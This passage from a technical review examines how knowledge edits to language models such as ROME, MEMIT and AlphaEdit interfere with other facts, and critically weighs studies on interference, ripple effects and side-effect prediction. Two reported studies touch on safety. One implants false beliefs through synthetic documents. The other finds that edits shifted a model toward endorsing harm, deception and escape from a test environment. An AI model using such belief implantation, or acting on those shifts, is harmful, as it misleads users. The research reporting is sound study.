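Hu and colleagues took 128 facts from CounterFact and computed p for every pair, in both directions, at every layer. The models were three sizes of GPT-2, three of Pythia, two of Llama-2, and GPT-J, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used only facts that all eleven models, including the smallest GPT-2, completed correctly, so the sample contains many facts that a model could guess from the name, such as which company makes the Nokia N70.

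Every layer of every model showed some overlap. The values of p averaged about zero, with a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, so most pairs barely overlapped while a few overlapped almost completely. Hu and colleagues summarised each distribution by its kurtosis, which is high when rare extreme values account for much of the spread, and they interpreted high kurtosis as weak superposition. Kurtosis tended to rise with model size within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families, and it was higher in early layers than in late ones. It was lower in Llama-2 than in the other two families, even though the Llama-2 models were larger.

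Kurtosis is an awkward measure of overlap because it stays the same if every p doubles, and a few extreme pairs can raise it greatly. Lists of the most strongly overlapping pairs are easier to interpret. Hu and colleagues published the top twenty for four models at layer 0, the first layer. The table gives p for the effect of an edit to the first subject on the second.

| Pair | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large | GPT-J |
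|---|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Mayakovsky → Vladimir Bukovsky | 0.98 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Mac OS X 10.1 → Windows 8.1 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Ilya Nikolaevich Ulyanov → Nikolay Nekrasov | 0.74 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Windows 95 → Windows 2000 | 0.61 | 0.35 or less | 0.07 or less |
| Nokia N70 → Nokia N80 | 0.61 | 0.35 or less | 0.07 or less |
| Twentieth-highest value in the model | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.07 |

The bottom row supports the claim that overlap falls with size, at least in the first layer. The lists also show the asymmetry in real models. In GPT-2 Small, an edit to Mayakovsky would reach Bukovsky with a coefficient of 0.98, compared with 0.87 in the other direction.

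### Related knowledge or shared name endings?

Hu and colleagues take the extreme pairs as a sign that the model binds related knowledge together. Mayakovsky, a poet, and Bukovsky, a dissident, were both native speakers of Russian, and Windows and Mac OS are both operating systems. But the paired names also end in the same letters or digits. Since the key comes from the last token of the name, the shared endings alone could explain the overlap.

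GPT-J's list strongly supports the simpler explanation. Its first fourteen entries, seven pairs counted in both directions, all have a p of 1.00. One pair is trivial because the University of Washington appears twice in the sample. Two others match a country with a longer version of its name, such as Afghanistan and the Kingdom of Afghanistan. The remaining four are the three pairs at the top of the table and a pair of French surnames, Trabaud and Rambaud. The next value is only 0.13, for Windows 2000 and the Honda S2000, followed by 0.12 for the video game *Final Fantasy X* and the Honda CBX, a motorcycle. By contrast, two Nokia phones, or two versions of Windows whose names end differently, reach 0.07 at most.

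GPT-J's design explains why the top values are exactly 1. In each layer, attention and the MLP run in parallel, so the MLP at layer 0 receives only the current token's starting vector, with no information from earlier tokens. Two names that end in the same token must therefore have identical keys there, whatever they refer to. In GPT-2, attention runs before the MLP and the starting vector also encodes the token's position, which would explain why the values for the same pairs are slightly below 1.

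Hu and colleagues add that an edit making French Mayakovsky's native language would also make it Bukovsky's. At layer 0 of GPT-J, the edit would apply the same shift to every name with that ending. But edits to GPT-J normally target layers 3 to 8, where the vector at the last token already contains information from the rest of the name. The matches for Michael Jordan and the BMW Z3 are better evidence of overlap in meaning, because the matching names share no ending.

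### Is overlap between keys superposition?

A key combines many features of a subject, so two keys overlap if they share a feature, even when the model stores every feature in its own perpendicular direction. Suppose a layer had separate axes for "Russian", "poet" and "dissident". Mayakovsky's key would be (1, 1, 0) and Bukovsky's (1, 0, 1), which gives a p of 0.5 if C is the identity. This layer has no superposition in Elhage and colleagues' sense, since it has a dimension for each of its three features. A nonzero p therefore does not show superposition.

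Shared features seem to carry much of the leakage. In *SUIT*, Park, Kim and Jo (2025) collected keys for 10,000 names from Llama-3-8B and found the strongest directions, which together held 40% of the keys' total squared length. Keys varied less between subjects along these directions than along the rest, so Park and colleagues treat them as general features, such as being a proper noun. They made 1,000 edits with MEMIT and measured how much of the change in the layer's output came through the general part of the key. It was 28% for the edited prompts and 68% for CounterFact's neighbouring prompts. With AlphaEdit, a version of MEMIT that uses null-space projection, the figures were 46% and 81%. Removing more of the general part from the edited key steadily improved locality, although edits began to fail when too much was removed. The simplest reading is that edits affect neighbouring prompts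 because their subjects resemble the edited one, though the general directions might themselves be blends of superposed features.

Whitening also complicates the measurements. Hu and colleagues compared angles between keys in the last layer of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. After whitening most angles were close to 90 degrees, while the raw keys showed no such pattern. They conclude that models try to store facts at right angles and that superposition occurs in the whitened space. But whitening pushes almost any large set of vectors towards right angles. Let C come from N keys with D entries each. The whitened keys then satisfy K̃K̃ᵀ = I, and for any edited key among them

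Σ p(kₑ, kⱼ)² = 1 / |k̃ₑ|², summed over all N keys

The average squared length of a whitened key is D/N. If the edited key has this length, the sum is N/D, and the typical size of p (its root mean square) is 1/√D, regardless of what the model has learned. For GPT-2 Small, where D is 3,072, this is about 0.018, and for GPT-J it is 0.008. These figures are only a rough guide because subject names are not a random sample of keys from Wikipedia. They suggest that much of the peak at zero, and some of the decline in overlap with model size, comes from whitening and wider layers rather than from facts being stored more separately. The heavy tails need another explanation, such as shared content and shared endings.

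### How fast does interference grow?

According to Hu and colleagues, interference accumulates linearly with the number of edits and eventually tends to infinity. Their formula does not imply this. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaEdit*, expanded the squared length of the disturbance into pairs of edits. Writing pᵢ for the coefficient between edit i and the affected fact, the expansion is

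|Σ pᵢδᵢ|² = Σ pᵢ²|δᵢ|² + Σ pᵢpₗ (δᵢ · δₗ), with the last sum over all pairs of different edits i and l

The disturbance grows linearly with the number of edits, n, if all the value shifts are equally long and point the same way, and all the coefficients are equal. If the shifts point in unrelated directions, or the coefficients are positive as often as negative, the last sum is close to zero and the disturbance grows with the square root of n. If every shift has length 1 and every coefficient has size 0.01, the disturbance after 10,000 edits has a length of 100 in the first case and about 1 in the second. Hu and colleagues' finding that p averages about zero makes the second case more plausible than they suggest.

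The experiment behind their claim cannot show how the length of a displaced vector grows as edits accumulate. They edited GPT-J with ROME until it forgot a set of unrelated facts, and found that its confidence in the right answers fell as the edits went on. Confidence depends only indirectly on the vector's length, so it could fall whether that length grew linearly, more slowly or faster. A collapse under ROME can also result from the inconsistent use of keys in the code its developers released.

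Other studies suggest that real growth can be faster than linear. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* provides some evidence about direction, though from a different setting.

In a 2026 paper, researchers edited models that handle images as well as text. Later edits kept changing the same small set of weights, mostly in the same direction, so their effects added up instead of cancelling. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) derives an upper bound on the disturbance from each new edit. This bound rises as edits accumulate, though the actual disturbance may rise more slowly than the bound.

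The value shifts themselves can also get longer. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, tracked the size of the edited matrix, measured as the sum of its squared entries. With C as the identity, one edit increases this sum by

(|v_new|² − |v_old|²) / |kₑ|²

where v_old and v_new are the edited fact's value before and after the edit. In the small example the value moves from (1, 1) to (1, 3), so the increase is (10 − 2)/2 = 4, and the sum goes from 2 to 6. Liu and colleagues found that in real models the search for a new value returns longer vectors when the matrix is larger. Those longer vectors then enlarge the matrix further. If each round adds a roughly constant percentage, growth is exponential, and their measurements on Llama-3 and GPT-J under MEMIT fit that pattern well.

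They also broke the loop by rescaling each new value, before the edit, to the length typical in an unedited model. They left the value's direction and the method for computing keys unchanged. On Llama-3, MEMIT then collapsed after about 1,500 edits instead of 400. AlphaEdit, which had collapsed after about 4,000, got through the whole test of 20,877. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that overlap between keys is the fundamental reason for failure. Overlap is necessary, because without it even a very long value shift would not reach another fact through the edited matrix. But with much the same overlap, a model could take a few hundred edits or several times as many before collapsing, depending on the length of the values.

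### Overlapping value shifts

The products δᵢ · δₗ in the expansion also depend on direction. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, examine this side of the problem. They write a single MEMIT edit as Δ = δuᵀ, where the row vector uᵀ depends only on the key and on C₀. To compare two edits a and b, they multiply the matching entries of the two updates and add up the results, which gives

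⟨Δₐ, Δ_b⟩ = (δₐ · δ_b)(uₐ · u_b)

The interaction between two edits is the product of a value part and a key part, so it is zero if either part is zero. Edits with a large positive interaction reinforce each other and disturb the rest of the matrix more, while edits with a large negative interaction partly cancel, so either may fail.

An edit can change another edited fact even when the interaction between the two edits is zero. Suppose we add a second edit to the small example with C as the identity, using the key (1, 0) and the value shift (2, 0). The two updates, [[0, 0], [1, 1]] and [[2, 0], [0, 0]], have no nonzero entry in common, and their interaction is zero. Yet the second edit moves the first fact's value by the full (2, 0), because p is 1 in that direction. Perpendicular value shifts do not prevent leakage, but they keep leaks from adding up along one line. Two leaks of length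 1 combine to a length of 1.41 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they are aligned. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perpendicular updates alone do not guarantee that a model's other behaviour is preserved.

Editing methods usually search for each new value separately, without accounting for the shifts from other edits. Chen and colleagues try to make every shift sparse, hoping that any two shifts will then change few of the same entries. They add an ℓ₁ penalty, proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the shift's entries, to MEMIT's loss. MEMIT already has an ℓ₂ penalty, but it depends on the squared entries and so barely affects small ones. The ℓ₁ penalty pushes small entries towards zero as hard as large ones.

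In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this kept the largest entries at their original size and shrank the smallest. Across 500,000 pairs of value shifts, the average size of δₐ · δ_b fell from 541 to 251. The shifts still produced the new answers almost as well, with the average loss rising only from 0.0152 to 0.0161.

Chen and colleagues then made 2,000 edits in a single batch. In the table, success and generalisation require the model to generate the exact new answer, and locality is the share of unrelated prompts for which the model's top prediction stays the same. Each cell gives two percentages for MEMIT, first without the ℓ₁ penalty and then with it.

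| Test set | Model | Success | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | GPT-2 XL | 75.0 → 87.6 | 43.3 → 46.3 | 62.9 → 67.1 |
| CounterFact | GPT-J | 99.4 → 99.5 | 66.9 → 67.8 | 72.6 → 76.6 |
| CounterFact | Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3 → 99.9 | 70.4 → 71.7 | 41.9 → 70.0 |
| zsRE | GPT-2 XL | 61.2 → 84.6 | 52.2 → 69.4 | 65.7 → 71.6 |
| zsRE | GPT-J | 96.6 → 89.1 | 92.5 → 92.8 | 82.1 → 87.6 |
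| zsRE | Qwen2.5-7B | 79.5 → 88.9 | 73.5 → 82.6 | 36.0 → 63.8 |

Locality improved in all six cases, and success improved in all but GPT-J on zsRE. With 10,000 CounterFact edits in Qwen, success rose from 5.7% to 59.0%, but locality rose only from 8.2% to 19.7%, so most unrelated predictions still changed. On GPT-2 XL and CounterFact, tripling the penalty's strength from the lowest setting tested raised locality from 63.0% to 67.1% but cut generalisation from 60.0% to 46.3%.

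The results are good evidence that the choice of value affects how much damage an edit does, but weaker evidence that reduced overlap is the reason. The leak is p times δ, so a shorter shift leaks less whatever its direction. Shortening every shift by 32%, without changing any angle, would lower the inner products by as much as Chen and colleagues observed. They reply that MEMIT already penalises length and that simply strengthening its ℓ₂ penalty makes results worse. This shows that it matters which entries shrink, but the benefit could still come from a shorter shift that keeps the parts needed for the new answer.

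The probability argument for sparsity does not settle this either. Chen and colleagues point out that two sparse shifts can use the same entries, and their guarantee is useful only if the expected number of shared entries is below one. In Qwen2.5-7B's residual stream, which has 3,584 dimensions, shifts that used entries at random could each use no more than about 60 before the expected overlap reached one. In practice, the penalty makes many entries small rather than exactly zero.

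Park and colleagues found a similar excess in ordinary value shifts. For each of 1,000 edits to Llama-3, they found the two directions that mattered most for replacing the old answer with the new one. Only 24% of the shift's squared length lay in those directions, but that part alone gave the new answer an average probability of 0.67, and the other 76% alone gave it 0.59. Either part is nearly enough to produce the new answer, so the usual search seems to return a longer shift than necessary.

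Cao and colleagues tested the effect of the value shifts' direction more directly. When the accumulated disturbance at a new edit's key was unusually large, they forced the new value shift to be nearly perpendicular to the earlier ones, and otherwise used AlphaEdit. After 3,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, success was 93.8%, compared with 85.9% for AlphaEdit alone, while locality was almost the same (53.3% compared with 53.2%). On Llama-3-8B, locality rose from 17.6% to 34.2%. Perpendicular shifts thus helped keep edits from disrupting one another in GPT-2 XL but did not protect the model's original facts. In Llama-3, they may have done both.

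Repairing both keys and values also works better than repairing keys alone. AlphaEdit already limits which keys trigger an update, but when Chen and colleagues added their sparse value shifts to it, locality on CounterFact rose from 60.5% to 75.4% in GPT-2 XL and from 38.2% to 71.1% in Qwen. Success and exact-answer generalisation rose as well. If overlapping keys were the whole problem, changing the values should have helped much less.

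## Which other answers change after one edit

An edit can shift another fact's value without changing the model's answer, so researchers also measure the answers. Losses are largest for other facts about the edited subject. Edits can also change answers about neighbouring subjects, and some evidence suggests they change how a model writes about unrelated topics.

### Other facts about the same subject

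ROME and MEMIT use the same key for questions about the Eiffel Tower's city and its builder, so the interference coefficient p between the two facts is 1. Editing the city therefore shifts the value for the builder question by the full amount. The model will still name the right builder only if the new value happens to preserve the information about the builder.

Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, tested how often this kind of information survives. They generated artificial facts linking 200 entities through 50 relations, with each fact written as three invented tokens for subject, relation and object. They trained small GPT-2-style models on these facts until the models answered about 99% correctly. In the "even" set, every link between entities was equally likely. In the "uneven" set, a few entities had many links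 and most had few, which is closer to real-world knowledge. Takahashi and colleagues then used ROME to attach a subject to a new object, and checked facts that should have stayed the same. The table gives the percentage that passed each check.

| Facts | Layers | Same subject: old answer still beats the edit's new object | Same subject: model still gives the old answer | Same relation, other subject: model still gives the old answer |
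|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 6 | 77 | 57 | 100 |
| Even | 12 | 90 | 40 | 100 |
| Even | 24 | 84 | 36 | 99 |
| Uneven | 6 | 83 | 48 | 100 |
| Uneven | 12 | 82 | 25 | 100 |
| Uneven | 24 | 49 | 17 | 100 |

The models kept almost all facts about other subjects but lost between 43% and 83% of the other facts about the edited subject. Many of the wrong answers were unrelated to the edit's target. The 12-layer model trained on the even set still ranked the old answer above the new object in 90% of cases but gave the old answer in only 40%, so some third answer came first in at least half of the cases. CounterFact's usual scoring would miss this damage because it compares only the old and new answers.

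The lost facts tended to involve relations that the model represented similarly to the edited one. In the uneven set, edits to subjects with more links also reduced accuracy more, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.94 between the number of links and the accuracy lost. This is partly because Takahashi and colleagues measured accuracy over all the facts, so losing a subject's facts lowers accuracy more when the subject has more of them.

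They attribute the survival of facts about other subjects to the size of the shift, which was smaller for those facts in every model. But size can't be the whole explanation, because nearly all the facts about other subjects survived in the 24-layer model trained on the uneven set, where their average shift was 80% as large as that for facts about the edited subject.

A second edit to the same subject runs into the same problem. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a basketball player called James. One edit moves him from the Lakers to the Warriors, and another changes his citizenship from the USA to England. Afterwards the model gives England as his country but Phoenix as his team. CounterFact can hardly detect such failures because it averages only 1.1 records per subject. Duan and colleagues therefore built S2RKE (for "same-subject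 related knowledge editing"), which has 22,064 edits to 4,503 subjects, or 4.9 per subject.

Duan and colleagues applied six editing methods to GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B and repeated each test 30 times. ROME, MEMIT and PMET, a variant of MEMIT, scored much worse when all the edits concerned one subject than when each concerned a different one. The first edit in a sequence also fared much worse if the last edit had the same subject. In GPT-J, the keys of two edits to one subject had a cosine similarity close to 1.

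With identical keys, the failure follows from the update formulas. After the first edit, the matrix returns a value that produces "Warriors". The second edit makes it return another value for the same key, and the search for that value rewards only the new citizenship and a general description of the subject. Nothing in it protects the team. Making both edits in one batch doesn't help. If two edits have the same key k and value shifts δ₁ and δ₂, MEMIT's formula changes the layer's output for that key by

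(δ₁ + δ₂) q / (1 + 2q), where q = kᵀC₀⁻¹k

When q is large, each fact gets half of its own shift and half of the other's.

Duan and colleagues conclude that only methods of this family have this problem. The interference is well supported, but their comparison is weaker evidence that other methods avoid it, because fine-tuning and the other methods they tested were less effective to begin with and so had less performance to lose. The interference matters in practice because someone who corrects one outdated fact about a person will often need to correct several.

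### Consequences that should follow

Editing one fact should change some other answers. If a player joins a new team, his league or coach may also change, while his nationality stays the same. RippleEdits, a test set by Roi Cohen and colleagues, pairs each edit with facts of both kinds. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare five editing methods on GPT-J. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did. Of the facts that should have stayed the same, 64.7% went from a right answer to a wrong one.

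AlphaEdit, the version of MEMIT with null-space projection, carried through more of the consequences of an edit than ROME (67% versus 60%), but it also damaged more of the facts that should have stayed the same (71% versus 66%). AlphaEdit is designed to protect existing knowledge, but no projection of the keys can separate two facts about one subject if they share a key.

The propagation rate is not comparable with the much lower 1% that Hase and colleagues found in their artificial world. Hase and colleagues made a single edit and tested facts that depended on it only probabilistically. In their main comparison, Huang and colleagues applied edits to one model in batches of ten and gave every method the related facts as extra edits, so their rates may not reflect the effect of one isolated edit.

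Huang and colleagues also grouped the edits by how close their keys were to those of the related facts. Facts that should have stayed the same went wrong more often when their keys were closer to the edit's, as the interference coefficient would predict. Edits propagated better to facts that should have changed when the keys were moderately close, but very close keys could make propagation worse when the facts needed different new answers. These are correlations across naturally occurring facts, so something else about closely related facts could be responsible. But they suggest that key overlap helps an edit spread only when the related facts need similar values.

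Most of these questions are one short step from the edit. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, looked further away. They tried to make Llama 3.3 70B accept 24 false statements, ranging from plausible news to claims that contradict basic science. One was that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. They compared three methods:

- weight edits with AlphaEdit
- an instruction in the prompt, chosen as the most effective of 20
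- further training on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, written as if the statement were true

The tests were tasks in which the baking temperature mattered, not direct questions about it. The model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery or estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false temperature or the true one, and skipped responses that fitted both.

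The effects of the prompt and the synthetic documents both carried over to such tasks, though less well for the most blatantly false statements. The effects of AlphaEdit did not carry over, and it often established one aspect or consequence of a statement without the rest. When challenged, the edited models tended to abandon the false statement, while the models trained on documents usually defended it.

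The comparison is informative about how people might use these methods, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a single edit. The synthetic documents spelled out background and implications, so they included answers to questions that a one-line edit leaves open, such as whether a year on Earth would have a different length if gravity weakened with the cube of distance. AlphaEdit needed the same description split into one-sentence edits. Sentences that shared a subject would have had nearly the same key, and edits with the same key overwrite each other, so AlphaEdit's poor result may come partly from conflicts between its own edits.

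Training on documents also has side effects. The model brought up the implanted statement in response to unrelated questions unless Slocum and colleagues mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages and put a tag at the start of each synthetic document. The new belief was not always consistent either. A model trained to accept the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

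### Neighbouring subjects

ROME and MEMIT look safest in tests on neighbouring subjects. But the prompts in the CounterFact test by Meng and colleagues name only the neighbour, while people usually mention related subjects together. For example, an article about the Louvre is likely to mention other museums.

*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) introduces CounterFact+, a stricter version of CounterFact that puts the edited statement before the test prompt. Suppose an edit changes the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. CounterFact checks a neighbour with the prompt "The native language of Montesquieu is". CounterFact+ uses "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The right answer to both is still French.

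Each cell in the table gives the percentage of prompts for which the model assigned a higher probability to the neighbour's true answer than to the edit's new one, first on CounterFact and then on CounterFact+. All results are for single edits.

| Model | Unedited | Constrained fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 75 → 46 | 52 → 21 | 72 → 11 | not tested |
| GPT-2 XL | 78 → 52 | 71 → 38 | 76 → 14 | 77 → 32 |
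| GPT-J | 83 → 63 | 79 → 54 | 79 → 33 | 82 → 40 |

The unedited models also did worse on CounterFact+, since any model tends to repeat a word that has just appeared in the prompt. Edited models should therefore be compared with unedited ones on the same prompts. ROME lowered GPT-J's score by 4 points and GPT-2 XL's by 2 on CounterFact, and by 30 and 38 points respectively on CounterFact+. MEMIT or ROME did best on CounterFact, but constrained fine-tuning, which generalises poorly to rewordings, did best on CounterFact+.

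Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues call this problem "loud facts". In one example, they edited GPT-2 Medium to place the Louvre in Rome. When the prompt mentioned the Louvre, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". Mentioning the Louvre also raised the score of "Vatican", which is neither the old answer nor the new one. To capture such changes, they measured the KL divergence between the edited and unedited models' next-word predictions. On GPT-2 XL, adding the edited statement to the prompt made this divergence about 22 times as large for ROME and 31 times as large for MEMIT. For constrained fine-tuning, it rose by only about a third.

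Overlap between keys cannot explain the extra damage. Even if Montesquieu's key has no overlap with Darrieux's, the token "Darrieux" in the prompt triggers the edited value in full, and attention can then carry it to later tokens. This fits Holmov and colleagues' finding that attention adds far more than usual after an edit. An edit can thus disturb another fact by leaking into that fact's own value or by entering through the context. The coefficient p does not measure damage that enters through the context.

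A weakness of CounterFact+ is that its prompts state the new answer as well as the edited subject, so an edited model might just be more inclined to repeat an answer that agrees with its weights. The Obama example suggests that mentioning the subject alone can be enough to change an answer, but it only illustrates the effect and doesn't measure it.

### Unrelated topics and general behaviour

All of these tests start from a list of facts expected to be at risk. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) instead searched for differences without deciding in advance what to look for. They applied ten ROME edits from zsRE to Llama-3-8B, one after another. One edit changed the place of death of the eighteenth-century theatre director Abel Seyler to Tirana, the capital of Albania.

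The search compared free-form text from the original and edited models on the same prompts. The prompts came from Persona (statements about personality and values), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), and BOLD (openings of Wikipedia sentences). For each group of related prompts, a language model read 20 responses from each version and described how the two sets differed. A second language model then used the description to judge which version had written each of several new, unlabeled responses. Pope and colleagues kept only descriptions that helped the second model do better than chance, after a correction for the large number of tests.

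The search confirmed differences in about 41 of 135 groups in Persona, 13 of 15 in TruthfulQA and 37 of 50 in BOLD. Three patterns recurred:

- The edited model often turned to Belarus, Albania or the USSR, whatever the prompt. In one group of BOLD prompts about entertainers, it routinely presented them as political figures.
- It answered personal questions in the style of a psychological test, with rating scales and diagnostic labels.
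- It more often endorsed dominance or maximising utility, and was readier to justify harm or deception.

Standard measures revealed little of this. Accuracy on the new answer was 100% for nine of the ten edits and 83% for the other, and locality averaged 80%. On Persona, the probability of answering "yes" rather than "no" changed by only about 0.015 on average.

The political drift plausibly comes from the content of the edits. Besides Tirana, they included one with Tajikistan, a former Soviet republic, as its new answer and one about the Kh-58, a Soviet missile. Pope and colleagues suggest that the test-like style comes from the question format of zsRE. Both explanations fit the results but were proposed afterward, and the study had only one edited model. Repeating the search three times shows that the differences in that model are stable, but not that other edits would have similar effects.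 A good check would be to make ten edits with answers in, say, South America. If the drift comes from the content of the edits, it should move there.

The ethical shift is the most worrying result and also the least certain. Pope and colleagues scored how well each description separates the two versions of the model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The confirmed descriptions averaged 0.71 on BOLD, but four of the examples they highlight on Persona scored only 0.58 to 0.61. These four concern ambition, escape from a test environment and willingness to do harm for a good cause. On prompts from other Persona categories, they scored between 0.49 and 0.56, which is close to guessing. The number of confirmed differences also fell by about half when two other language models were the judges.

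When Pope and colleagues applied the search to a version of Llama-2 trained to forget Harry Potter, it confirmed no differences on Persona, so it does not simply find differences everywhere. Ten ROME edits therefore seem able to change a model's writing well outside the edited facts. The study cannot show what one edit would do, because all ten were made to the same model. Ten is still far fewer than the hundreds or thousands of edits after which models lose general abilities.

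### Predicting which answers will change

Checking every answer after every edit is impractical, so it would help to know beforehand which facts are at risk. Similarity of topic is an imperfect guide. In 2025, Jianchen Wang and colleagues distinguished ripple effects within the same entity from those in hidden space, which occur between facts with similar internal vectors, even if a person would consider the facts unrelated. Their editing method, SIR, checks for hidden-space damage after an edit and then edits the model again to repair it.

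Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, try to predict such damage before any edit. Their measure, CLaRE (Critical Layer Representation Entanglement), compares the residual streams of two facts at the last token of each subject's name. They take the vectors from the last of the layers that causal tracing identifies as important for recall, about a third of the way up the model. If these vectors are hᵢ and hⱼ, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

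CLaRE(i, j) = (hᵢ · hⱼ) / (|hᵢ| |hⱼ|)

The main alternative is GradSim, which Jiaxin Qin and colleagues proposed in 2024. It also computes a cosine, but between the two facts' gradients, which are the directions in which training on each fact would move all the model's weights. One gradient for Llama-3-8B takes up 32 gigabytes, whereas the vector that CLaRE needs takes up 16 kilobytes.

To test both measures, Baser and colleagues assembled 11,427 facts and sampled 1,000 pairs for each of three models. They edited one fact in each pair and recorded how much the model's output changed for the other, the control fact. They recorded this change in two ways: as the logit shift, which is the distance between the model's scores for all the words in its vocabulary before and after the edit, and as the absolute change in the log probability of the control fact's original answer. The table gives rank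 correlations between predicted and actual changes, where 1 would mean the prediction ranked all the pairs correctly. Each range covers five editing methods, including ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit.

| Model | GradSim, logit shift | CLaRE, logit shift | GradSim, log-probability | CLaRE, log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.54–0.56 | 0.85–0.92 | 0.53–0.56 | 0.75–0.82 |
| GPT-J | 0.63–0.69 | 0.86–0.92 | 0.51–0.60 | 0.80–0.85 |
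| Llama-3-8B | 0.39–0.47 | 0.80–0.88 | 0.31–0.47 | 0.70–0.80 |

CLaRE did better than GradSim for every model and editing method. This makes sense if most of the damage comes from overlap at the edited layers, because GradSim also counts similarity in weights that the edit doesn't change. CLaRE is closely related to the interference coefficient p, but it uses the residual stream rather than the whitened key. It also gives the same score in both directions, although an edit to one fact can disturb another much more than the reverse. Baser and colleagues did not test p as a predictor, and it might do better than CLaRE.

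The correlations probably overstate how well CLaRE would work on an arbitrary pair of facts. Baser and colleagues chose the pairs to cover a wide range of logit shifts, which they had measured in a trial with AlphaEdit, so they selected the sample partly by the outcome they wanted to predict. Suppose that 95 of every 100 pairs barely change and that their order is random. If CLaRE reliably picked out the other five, its rank correlation would still be weak on a random sample, but it would be strong on a sample spread evenly over small and large changes. The comparison with GradSim is safer because they tested both measures on the same pairs.

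The correlations with the logit shift for Llama-3 are lower, only 0.62 to 0.71, in a layer-by-layer analysis that Baser and colleagues describe as using the same pairs. This discrepancy is unexplained. The lower correlations would still be higher than GradSim's, but by a smaller margin.

Pairs of facts with a CLaRE score below about 0.7 changed little after an edit, while above 0.7 the changes rose steeply and varied more. Counting the pairs above this threshold gives a rough idea of how prone a model is to side effects. In GPT-J, the fact that Kate Winslet is a British citizen scores above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts, or 11% of the collection. The most connected fact in Llama-3, the name of Poland's head of government, scores above 0.7 with only 89. These are counts of similar vectors, but nobody edited Winslet's citizenship to see whether the 1,257 other answers changed.

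Often, two facts have a high score but editing one barely changes the other. In GPT-2 XL, the capitals of Denmark and Sweden have a score of 0.88, but changing Denmark's capital to London changed the log-probability of "Stockholm" by only 0.07, or about 7% in probability. Baser and colleagues list other pairs as barely affected even though the changes were not so small. After an edit made French the official language of the Italian Republic, the log-probability of "Dutch" for the Dutch Republic changed by 2.12. If they used natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability changed by a factor of about eight.

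CLaRE also predicts only the size of a change, and a large change is not always harmful. Both outcome measures treat an answer that becomes more likely the same as one that becomes less likely. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the answer about its country should change and the answer about its builder should not, but CLaRE cannot distinguish the two. The logit shift can also be large when the model's output stays the same, because adding the same number to every token's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, adding 0.1 to each score produces a logit shift of about 22.

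Since CLaRE compares facts one pair at a time, it also cannot predict damage that appears only when the prompt mentions the edited subject. Its most promising use is finding facts that an editing method should protect, including facts about other subjects that people would not think to list. In one cluster of 1,149 closely connected facts in GPT-J, 88% of the links connected facts about different subjects. Baser and colleagues suggest protecting the rest of a cluster whenever someone edits a fact in it, but they have not yet built this into an editing method.

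## How an edit distorts the arrangement of related concepts

CLaRE and similar measures compare facts two at a time. But some knowledge concerns a whole group of concepts, such as the order of the months, and a model may store it in the arrangement of the group's vectors. An edit that disturbs this arrangement could change answers about every member of the group.

### Months in a ring

In several language models, the internal vectors for the twelve months form a ring in calendar order when projected onto a suitable plane. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024) found such rings for months and weekdays and tested whether models use them. On prompts such as "Four months from January is", Llama 3 8B got 143 of 144 right. The researchers moved the vector at the month's name to another month's place on the ring and replaced the rest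 of that vector with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. GPT-2 also has the rings but got only 10 of the 144 right, so having a ring isn't enough for a model to do this arithmetic.

Later work suggests that the model uses the ring to identify the month but not to do the arithmetic. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) traced how Llama-3.1-8B works out which month comes six months after August. Around layer 18, the model adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, and later layers convert 14 into February. Copying the relevant part of the internal state from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months usually made the model answer "February". At the last token, where the model produces its answer, Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a ring until layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

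The space between neighbouring points on a ring may not represent anything. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved a weekday's vector around the ring in equal steps at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B. The output barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days, as if the model had seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. A model like this could still work after a small displacement but fail abruptly after a larger one.

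### An artificial world with three circular orders

Nishi, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, propose that edits distort such arrangements and that this explains why edited models lose knowledge and reasoning ability. They call the distortion representation shattering. They studied it in a small transformer trained on data from an artificial world, where the correct arrangement is known.

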